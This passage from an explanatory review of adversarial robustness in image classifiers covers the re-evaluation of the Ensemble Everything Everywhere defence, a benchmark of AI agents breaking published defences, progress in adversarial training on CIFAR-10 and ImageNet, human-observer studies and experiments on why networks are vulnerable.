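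Fort and Lakshminarayanan took ResNet152, a standard network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on each CIFAR dataset. They tested it at ε = 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences. Their best model without adversarial training combined three separately trained copies of the defence and had about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. The leading networks on RobustBench, both adversarially trained, had 73.7% and 42.7%. A little adversarial training raised the new defence's figures to 78% and 51%.

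The CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 images, so their margin of error is seven or eight percentage points, which is larger than the 78% model's lead. The CIFAR-100 figures came from 512 images, so the lead there is less likely to be due to chance. The added adversarial training used FGSM, which had often produced networks that resisted little besides one-step attacks.

### Why interpretable gradients looked like evidence

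Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that a model is robust if attacks on it usually produce changes that people can interpret. They started with a plain grey image and followed the gradient towards a chosen class for 400 steps. Their network produced recognisable pictures of the class, whereas an ordinary network produces something that looks like noise. When they allowed changes of up to 128/255 to a photograph of a pear, the attack added an edge that divided the pear into two apples.

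*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) explains why this was persuasive. If following the gradient produces a recognisable cat, the gradient contains useful information, which suggests that the defence isn't masking the gradient. Researchers had also seen interpretable gradients in networks known to be robust. However, a network can have interpretable gradients without being robust. ME-Net, which deletes and reconstructs pixels, was an earlier example. The grey-image experiment also put no limit on the perturbation. A loss surface may slope in a useful direction over long distances but be too rough for an attack that must stay within 8/255.

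Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested for gradient masking by changing parts of CrossMax. On a CIFAR-100 network with light adversarial training, replacing the k-th highest score with the mean lowered robust accuracy from 57.8% to 39.1%. They argued that the drop would have been much larger if CrossMax were masking gradients. But one would also expect a drop of nearly 19 points if taking the k-th highest score had made the attack miss some adversarial examples, so the test was inconclusive.

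### Two signs that the original attack was too weak

Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss on a two-dimensional slice through the space of possible images. One axis ran from a test image towards an adversarial example, and the other ran in a random perpendicular direction. The surface was full of large spikes where a gradient attack would easily get stuck. It became much smoother when they used the same random noise and shifts for every evaluation, although one significant dip remained. Averaging the loss over many random draws left small spikes but showed a stable overall slope. Much of the roughness therefore came from the defence's randomness, which an attacker can average out.

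They also ran a unit test for attacks, devised by Zimmermann and colleagues. Like a unit test for software, it uses a case with a known answer. The evaluator removes the defended network's last layer and trains a new one so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The new classes are meaningless, but the rest of the defence stays in place, including anything that obstructs the attacker. A strong enough attack should succeed on every image, but the attack from the original evaluation succeeded on only 60%.

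An attack can pass this test and still be inadequate, because the planted adversarial examples may be easier to find than real ones. A failure is much more informative. AutoAttack's failure meant that the defence's high accuracy under AutoAttack was not good evidence of robustness.

### From 62% to 11%

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence themselves with the released code. The strongest models in the original paper were not public, so the team's results apply directly only to the released version. Under AutoAttack, this version had 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as its developers had reported for it.

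In the most important change, Zhang and colleagues replaced the CrossMax vote with a simple mean, made adversarial examples against that version, and used them on the full defence. The mean lets the attacker follow gradients from all the layers, and an image that fools most of the layers is likely to fool the vote too. They then averaged the gradients over the defence's randomness, as in earlier attacks on randomised defences. Finally, they tuned the number of steps and random draws and used a margin loss like Carlini and Wagner's. Each row of the table from the third PGD row onwards adds to the attack in the row above it.

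| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD, made against the version with a mean | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| PGD, with gradients averaged over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| PGD, with tuning and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from PGD and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

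The second attack used Auto-PGD, one of the methods in AutoAttack. It first allowed perturbations of up to 3ε, which made promising directions easier to find, then lowered the limit to 2ε and finally to the permitted ε. This attack alone reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100.

These figures come from only 100 test images, so a measured accuracy of 11% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 6% and 19%. Even 19% is far below 61.8%, and well below the 44% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept under AutoAttack. The defence does seem to have some robustness, because similar attacks reduce an undefended network's accuracy to about zero.

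The attacks required no new technique. Plain PGD with 500 steps did better than AutoAttack, probably because taking so many steps reduced the effect of the randomness.

### The error in the first version of the attack

The first version of this evaluation, from November 2024, reported that the defence's accuracy fell almost to zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes how he found that the attack had exceeded the 8/255 limit.

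The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the code limited the new change to 8/255 but measured it from the previous round's output instead of the original image. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. One image that Fort published was changed by up to 83/255 and was obviously damaged. The near-zero result was therefore not a reliable measure of the defence's accuracy at 8/255.

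Fort identified the error shortly before a conference in December 2024. Zhang confirmed it by email on 10 December, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, apologised publicly two days later. The corrected version also includes results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. The PGD and Auto-PGD attacks it reports give accuracies within three points of each other, so another large error is less likely, although both attacks depend on replacing CrossMax with a mean.

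The correction withdrew the claim that the defence had almost no robustness, but not the finding that AutoAttack had greatly overestimated that robustness. Fort tested a stronger model that used all 54 of the network's available layers, and measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under his own properly limited attack, a figure he called preliminary. This is higher than Zhang and colleagues' 13.6%, but the models were different.

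Fort also argued that some of the successful attacks shouldn't count as failures of the defence. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of classes. Most people chose the same classes as the network, labelling a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. If an 8/255 change alters what a picture shows, a robust classifier should change its answer. But two examples can't show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of their perturbations were interpretable but others did not seem to be.

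Attacks need checking as carefully as defences. To catch errors like the one in their first version, Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program that uses the original data and defence.

### Using AI agents to break defences

Zhang and colleagues think that breaking a defence now mainly requires applying known techniques rigorously, which makes it a good task to automate. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can do it. An agent gets the paper that proposed a defence, the defence's code, a working way to run it, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images. It has to alter the images within the limit, and it succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy. The benchmark scores the images directly, so an agent gets no credit for merely reporting success.

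Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers for defences and narrowed them down to 211 that proposed sufficiently different defences and had public code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of work, often because it needed outdated software. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course, for a total of 75.

Their agent gets the defence running in a standard form, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM and then extends this to PGD. In the first results, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code, breaking 11 of the 51 implementations (21%). It got 31 of them running and made 22 differentiable, so most of its failures came before it had a usable gradient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the research implementations but did best on the course exercises, breaking 18 of the 24.

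Some of these failures had little to do with adversarial examples. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an old version of the machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence was also in the benchmark, and the most successful agent reduced its accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.7%.

In updated results for *AutoAdvExBench*, presented at a conference in July 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the defences in the research code and 79% of those in the exercises. All the agents together broke 37% and 87%. Even a perfect attacker would probably score below 100% on the research code, because it includes several forms of adversarial training. The best adversarially trained networks keep more than half of their clean accuracy under every attack tried so far.

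These scores are well over a year old and probably understate what current agents can do. The project's public table of agent runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Related work suggests that progress has been fast. *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents developed white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, though the targets were language models rather than image classifiers.

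In the March 2025 tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so researchers could easily run an agent against every new defence before publishing it. This would catch some mistakes early, but a defence that survived would still need to be tested with a careful tailored attack, because agents can miss weaknesses, as they did in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence.

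## Benchmark results for adversarial training, compared with human observers

Adversarial training has outlasted every other empirical defence. Between 2017 and 2024, researchers raised the accuracy of adversarially trained networks on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 44% to about 74%. An ordinary network classifies about 95% of unaltered images correctly. People can recognise most of the images that still fool the best network, though some are so altered that people misclassify them too.

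### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on images as they are. Mądry and colleagues looked instead for weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has done as much damage as the perturbation set S allows:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images x and their labels y. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, finding the worst perturbation for each image while the weights stay fixed, and the developer solves the outer minimisation. Statisticians have studied objectives of this form since Abraham Wald's work in 1939, and three papers applied one to adversarial examples in 2015. Those papers mostly approximated the inner maximum with a single step, so their networks remained vulnerable to attacks that used several steps.

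Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner problem. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, their training procedure does the following:

1. Move each image to a random point in its perturbation set.
2. Take seven PGD steps of 2/255 each, staying within 8/255 of the original.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, and adjust the weights to lower that loss.

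For MNIST, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), with a step size of 0.01 and a perturbation limit of ε = 0.3. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training with k steps takes k + 1 times as long as ordinary training.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem explains why this can work. If δ* is the worst perturbation for the current weights, a small enough change in the weights that lowers the loss at x + δ* also lowers the maximum loss over the whole set. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, so it does not strictly apply here, because real networks have kinks in their loss and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on their observation that the loss on PGD examples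 fell steadily during training.

### Does resisting PGD mean resisting every gradient attack?

The defence is only as good as PGD's solution to the inner problem. As described in the opening section, PGD runs from 100,000 starting points ended at very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues also checked that these runs had not all found the same point. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them. The loss surface therefore had many separate peaks of nearly the same height. If all the peaks that gradients can reach are about equally high, an attacker who uses only gradients gains little from a cleverer search, so a network that resists PGD should resist that search too.

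This conjecture has held up well for the CIFAR-10 network they trained. AutoAttack later lowered the network's measured accuracy only slightly, even though it includes a method that uses no gradients.

The conjecture does not hold for every network. The adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, for example, lost nearly all its accuracy once attackers smoothed out its gradients. Even where the conjecture holds, only a proof can rule out an isolated peak in the loss that no gradient leads to.

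### Larger networks and the first results

A fairly simple boundary can separate the classes if a classifier only has to label the original images correctly, but a robust classifier usually needs a more complicated one because the boundary has to stay outside a box around each image. Mądry and colleagues therefore expected robustness to require larger networks, and compared a standard CIFAR-10 network with one whose layers were ten times wider.

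| Training images | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, wide | Accuracy under 20-step PGD, standard | Accuracy under 20-step PGD, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.7% | 95.2% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 87.4% | 90.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, widening the network raised accuracy on unaltered images by eight percentage points but accuracy under attack by only two. Size mattered more among small networks. On MNIST, the smallest networks assigned every image to the same class after PGD training, although they classified accurately when trained on unaltered digits.

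A larger MNIST network did much better, classifying 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything, and each subtracted a threshold from every pixel and set negative results to zero. Any pixel that stays below the threshold after the attack therefore has no effect. Thresholding works for nearly black-and-white digits, but it would destroy most of the information in a photograph. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, the networks misclassified every test image under PGD.

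### TRADES

The original objective trains only on attacked images, which costs clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, a loss that treats accuracy and stability separately:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises any change in the answer under attack, even if the original answer was wrong.

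Suppose there are two classes, and the network assigns the correct one a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% on the attacked one. The first term is about 0.11 and the divergence is about 0.23. With β = 5, the total is about 1.24, nearly all of it from the divergence. The developer chooses β, and a higher value increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

On the public ranking RobustBench, the TRADES network has 53.08% accuracy under attack, nine points more than the 2017 network of the same architecture. Its clean accuracy is 84.92%, two points less. According to a 2025 study reviewed in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), TRADES can also mask gradients if the developer chooses the batch size, learning rate and β badly. Researchers therefore still have to attack each new TRADES network properly before trusting its score.

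### Robustness that does not carry over to new images

Mądry and colleagues reported that their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 100% accuracy under PGD on its 50,000 training images, but less than 50% on test images at the same attack strength. The network was large enough to fit the training images under attack, so its low test accuracy was a failure to generalize. This gap is much smaller in ordinary training, where a network can fit the training set and still classify 95% of test images correctly.

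The attack here is strong, unlike in FGSM training, and the network resists it, but only around the images it was trained on. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) showed that accuracy under attack can start to fall on test images while it is still rising on training images, so stopping training early helps. Training on more images addresses the problem more directly and produced most of the later progress.

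### How CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 44% to 74%

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if anyone has found one. It accepts a defence only if its gradients are generally non-zero, it makes no random choices and it runs no optimisation on each input. In Croce and colleagues' experience, defences that break these rules often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness. The table shows the main steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with figures from the ranking.

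| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2017 | PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Much larger network, with extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation, with extra photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
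| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Modified architecture, 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Several things usually changed at once, so it is hard to tell exactly how much each contributed. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, the source of the 2020 entry, allows two fairly clean comparisons. Its largest network had 57.14% accuracy under attack without extra photographs and 65.87% with them, a gain of almost nine points. A smaller network with the extra photographs had 62.76%, so the larger size added about three points.

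A generative model can produce synthetic images that resemble those in CIFAR-10. Networks with the same architecture as the largest 2020 network had 64.20% accuracy under attack when trained with one million synthetic images, and 66.10% with 100 million. In 2023, training with 50 million images from a better generator gave 70.69%. Image quality therefore seems to matter more than quantity, although training methods also improved over those years.

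The network in the last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Its clean accuracy is only about a point below that of the ordinary network in the first row, so most of the earlier loss in clean accuracy has gone. Its accuracy is still 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones.

### Claims of higher scores since 2024

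In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10. Wang also reported a higher score, 76.4%, after adding a new final stage to the same network. This stage compares an image's internal representation with typical representations of each class, some of which it computes from the other images in the same batch.

Such additions call for caution. In three earlier cases on RobustBench, researchers added a component to an adversarially trained network and its score under AutoAttack went up. In each case, stronger attacks then showed that the extended network was less robust than the original.

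| Addition | Original network | Extended network, AutoAttack | Extended network, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block (2021) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 record network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Wang knew that the new stage obscured gradients, and attacked it through two smoother substitute networks and with an attack that uses no gradients. That is a better test than AutoAttack alone, but it covered only a quarter of the test images and used 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100. Nobody else appears to have attacked the defence yet. It scored 2.3 points higher than the original network, which scored 74.1% in the same test. The record of similar additions suggests that a tailored attack could easily remove this gain.

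### Results on ImageNet

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, by Singh, Croce and Hein, notes that early research on adversarial training mainly used small images and one family of networks. The paper presents a training scheme for ImageNet that works across several newer architectures. ImageNet tests usually set the perturbation limit ε at 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR-10.

Wang lists a Swin-L network, a type of vision transformer, as first on RobustBench for ImageNet at that ε. On a sample of 5,000 images, Wang measured its accuracy as 78.5% without an attack and 58.3% under attack. The gap is again about 20 points, even though the attacker may change each value only half as much.

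*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), by a different Wang, had already reported 71.0% under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images. Unless the two tests differed in ε or some other important way, this network is more robust than the ImageNet network that leads the public ranking. In either case, scale seems to help on ImageNet as it did on CIFAR-10.

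### Would more scale close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much scale alone could improve adversarial robustness. They trained eight WideResNets, the standard type of network for this problem, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. The training images came from seven versions of three image generators. They measured image quality with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, which would be 0 for a perfect generator. The seven versions had FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65. They used four of these versions to make training sets of 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images, and the other three to make sets of 5, 10 and 30 million. Each network trained on almost every image only once.

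All the networks used TRADES with β = 5 and ten PGD steps. Each training update required about as much computation as 27 forward passes, compared with about three for an ordinary update. The whole project took 238 training runs and more than 10²² arithmetic operations.

They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images:

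loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28

E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. Doubling N or D removes only about 15% of the corresponding term. E stays the same at any scale. Poorer images raise E and lower B, so the floor is higher and adding data lowers the total by less.

For the largest of the eight networks, with 100 million images from the best generator, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. More than three quarters of the loss is therefore in the term that scale cannot reduce. A second fitted formula converts loss to accuracy:

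accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss

This gives about 71% for that network. With perfect images and unlimited N and D, only 0.48 of the loss remains, which corresponds to just under 90% accuracy. With unlimited images from the best generator available, the same calculation gives about 84%.

Getting close to the 90% plateau would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to perform that many. Their own record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the predicted total is several hundred million times larger.

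The formula was useful for shorter extrapolations. It accurately predicted the loss for two generators whose results had not been used to fit it. According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network less than a third of its size, trained with about the same computation, reached 71.59%, compared with the record holder's 70.69%.

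The plateau is much less certain than these shorter-range predictions because it depends on extending a curve across nearly nine orders of magnitude of computation, and on a conversion to accuracy that has not been tested on any network above 74%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted an alternative formula that puts the floor at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would mean a plateau of about 87%. The curve describes only one training method and one family of networks, so a better method could have a different floor. They conclude that perfect robustness is impossible, but a fitted curve can at most show that this method will not achieve it. The estimate of the computation required supports a more modest conclusion, that scaling up current methods will not be enough to solve the problem.

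### People looking at the same attacked images

Perfect robustness may be impossible on this benchmark because a change of up to 8/255 per value could alter some images so much that the original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had altered so that their best network misclassified them.

Three people classified every altered image and marked each answer as high or low confidence. They classified the unaltered versions afterwards, so they could not use their memory of the originals. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, and at least 21% lower for every participant. GPT-4, included as a fourth observer, classified 44.12% of the altered images correctly.

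The comparison between people and the network assumes that people would correctly classify the other 7,371 altered images, which the network got right. On that assumption, average human accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46%, very close to the plateau from the scaling formula. That figure implies that the three people got about 64% of the 2,629 difficult images right.

This figure probably overestimates human robustness. People make some mistakes on easy images, and if they got 97% of the other 7,371 right, their overall accuracy would be about 88%. More importantly, the attack targeted the network. If an attacker could optimise a perturbation against a particular person, that person would presumably make more mistakes, and Bartoldson and colleagues say that their numbers don't measure this. The agreement between 90.46% and the plateau could therefore be partly a coincidence.

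The human sample was also very small, with only three people. All three belonged to the research team and knew what the experiment was about, which could have made them quicker to see an altered image as ambiguous. They had no special training for the task. Each person's score is precise because it is based on thousands of images, but a sample of three colleagues is not enough to estimate how much people in general vary.

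### How many failures are the attack's fault?

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of four observers (three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 of the 2,629 images were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had produced something like a different animal. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

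Invalid images account for about 28% of the network's failures. In the other 72%, the image still matched its label, at least to some observers. After removing the invalid images from the benchmark, Bartoldson and colleagues put the network's accuracy at 79.49% and people's at 96.46%, a gap of about 17 points.

Even 79.49% somewhat overstates the network's accuracy. The team looked for invalid images only among those the network had misclassified, so every image they removed was one of its errors. Some of the 7,371 altered images it classified correctly may also have been invalid, and a full screening would have removed those too. The list of invalid images depends on the network under attack, so a different network would need a new list.

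The experiment does show that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark. When an attack alters a picture of a horse so that people see a dog, the benchmark still counts "horse" as the only correct answer. A network could in principle score 100% by still labelling such pictures "horse", but nobody would want a classifier that does this. Fort had made the same point about two altered photographs he showed in a lecture. The problem may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker ten-step attack used in training had made a picture of a horse look partly like a dog, while the network was still being trained to label it a horse.

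A better target would be the accuracy that people achieve on the same images. The best network is well short of that too.

### Earlier experiments on human observers

Other researchers had already found that adversarial changes can affect people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) attacked ordinary networks and briefly showed people the altered images. Participants were less accurate when they had to answer quickly, but were generally not fooled when they had enough time to look. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also found that small changes designed to fool machines can influence what people see.

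*Robustified ANNs reveal wormholes between human category percepts* (Gaziv et al., 2023) used ImageNet photographs and limited the ℓ2 norm of the changes. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, people were easier to fool when the attacked network had been robustly trained, and extra time did not always help them find the right answer.

The type of network probably explains much of the difference between these experiments. An ordinary network relies on patterns that people don't notice, so an attack can fool it without changing what the picture appears to show. A robust network ignores many of those patterns, so an attacker has to change features that people also use, such as edges and textures. Invalid images therefore become more common as networks improve, and a benchmark that counts them as failures will increasingly understate progress.

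### Perturbations that the network did not train on

All these scores are for attacks limited to the same norm and ε as in training. When Mądry and colleagues tested other limits, their networks did at least as well at smaller values of ε as at the training value. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the training limit of 0.3, as one would expect from a network that relies on fixed thresholds.

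The same MNIST network also seemed to resist ℓ2 perturbations. It kept good accuracy against PGD even at an ℓ2 size of 4.5, where some digits would confuse a person. However, PGD relies on gradients, and the thresholds in the network's first layer make the gradient zero for darker pixels. PGD could easily have missed adversarial examples, so this result is weak evidence of ℓ2 robustness.

Training a network to resist small attacks can reduce its accuracy under ordinary disturbances. Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, compared with 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% for three adversarially trained networks. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which does improve accuracy on average across the standard set of corruptions.

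Scale somewhat improves protection against attacks not used in training. The billion-parameter ImageNet network from Wang (2024) trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, but it beat the best earlier networks of that kind by about 14% under ℓ2 attacks and 13% under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes.

An attacker who can choose among several kinds of perturbation is much harder to stop. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing. Some of those attacks may also have been strong enough to confuse people, so the result is not directly comparable with the scores at 8/255. In Talluri's own tests on leading CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under the worst type of perturbation was 23.5 points below the average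 over all types. A network's ranking for one norm therefore gives little indication of how well it would resist an attacker who can use another.

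## Experiments on why trained networks are vulnerable

The best CIFAR-10 network is still about 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Whether anyone can close that gap depends partly on why networks are vulnerable. If adversarial examples come from accidents of training, better training might remove them without reducing accuracy. If they come from patterns that predict the class but that an attacker can easily change, a robust network cannot rely on those patterns.

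### Rare pockets or too much linearity

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" of the input space. A test image would almost never land in a pocket by chance, but every image would have one nearby. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every one of them.

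Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned this comparison into a classifier. It is meant to separate positive from negative numbers, but it misclassifies every rational number. A number drawn at random is practically certain to be irrational, so the classifier passes any random test, but an attacker needs only a tiny change to reach a rational number. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why a deep network would learn such a strange rule.

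The idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets is consistent with the finding that random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes of the same size. It fits the transfer results poorly, because if each network had its own pockets, two networks trained on different images should rarely share them.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed almost the opposite cause, that networks respond too linearly, so many tiny changes to the input add up when they all push the output the same way. They moved an image of a digit along the FGSM direction and recorded the network's logits at each ε. The logits changed linearly with ε over long stretches, and the wrong answers formed one broad, continuous region. Purely linear classifiers were also vulnerable. One that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of the digits when they were perturbed with ε = 0.25.

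"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested whether averaging the predictions of twelve networks would remove the quirks of individual networks. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples designed to fool the whole ensemble, and even 87.9% of those designed to fool only one of its networks.

Their test of transfer gave a more mixed result. They made adversarial examples on a deep network and tested them on a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near stored reference points. When the linear classifier and the deep network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, which suggests that the deep network had learned something close to a linear rule. But when the RBF network, the least linear of the three, and the deep network were both wrong, they also agreed 54.3% of the time, far more than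 chance would give with nine wrong classes. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that the RBF network was partly linear too. It could equally mean that all three models had learned the same patterns from the data.

The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM examples, though with an average confidence of only 1.2%. But it generalised poorly, and every deeper version that was non-linear enough to resist attack had a high error rate on its training images.

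There are two problems with linearity as a full explanation. The first concerns networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is made of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces. This disproves the strict form of the hypothesis, though neighbouring pieces may have similar slopes. The second problem is that a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change but also gives the classifier more real evidence. High dimension explains why aligned changes do more than random ones, but not why a trained network gives so much weight to directions in which the images themselves hardly differ.

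### Training a network on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks give weight to those directions because they help to predict the class. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

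E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a faint stripe pattern has an average strength of +2 in pictures of cats and −2 in pictures of dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 8. The pattern helps distinguish cats from dogs, so ordinary training will use it, but the attacker can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues call such a pattern a useful, non-robust feature.

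To find out whether real datasets contain such features, they built a training set in which nothing else could help:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every class to another one.
3. They added a small adversarial perturbation that made the network classify the image as the target.
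4. They gave the altered image the target class as its new label.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images, and tested it on unaltered test images with the correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks almost entirely mislabelled. A picture that still looks like a dog is labelled "cat", and only the faint perturbation connects it to that label. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images.

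| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. With the fixed rule, every dog in the training set might have the label "cat", so someone who learned from the visible content would call every test dog a cat and score zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps it recognise real cats.

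This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial perturbations are meaningless noise that happens to fool one network. It also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar images will learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the set with shifted labels. Those that learned most from it were also most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

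In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. Using an adversarially trained network, they altered randomly chosen images until the network's last hidden layer responded to each as it did to a particular training image. Ordinary training on these altered images gave a network with good accuracy on clean images and substantial accuracy under attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this for *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, but robust accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255 was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features.

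*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (April 2026) applied the mislabelling procedure to five medical datasets and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

### Objections to the experiment

The perturbations might carry faint traces of visible features as well as invisible ones. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy on the set with random labels. Ilyas and colleagues had designed the set with shifted labels to rule this out, since its visible features all point to the wrong class. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they acknowledged the leakage and cited the shifted-label set as their control for it.

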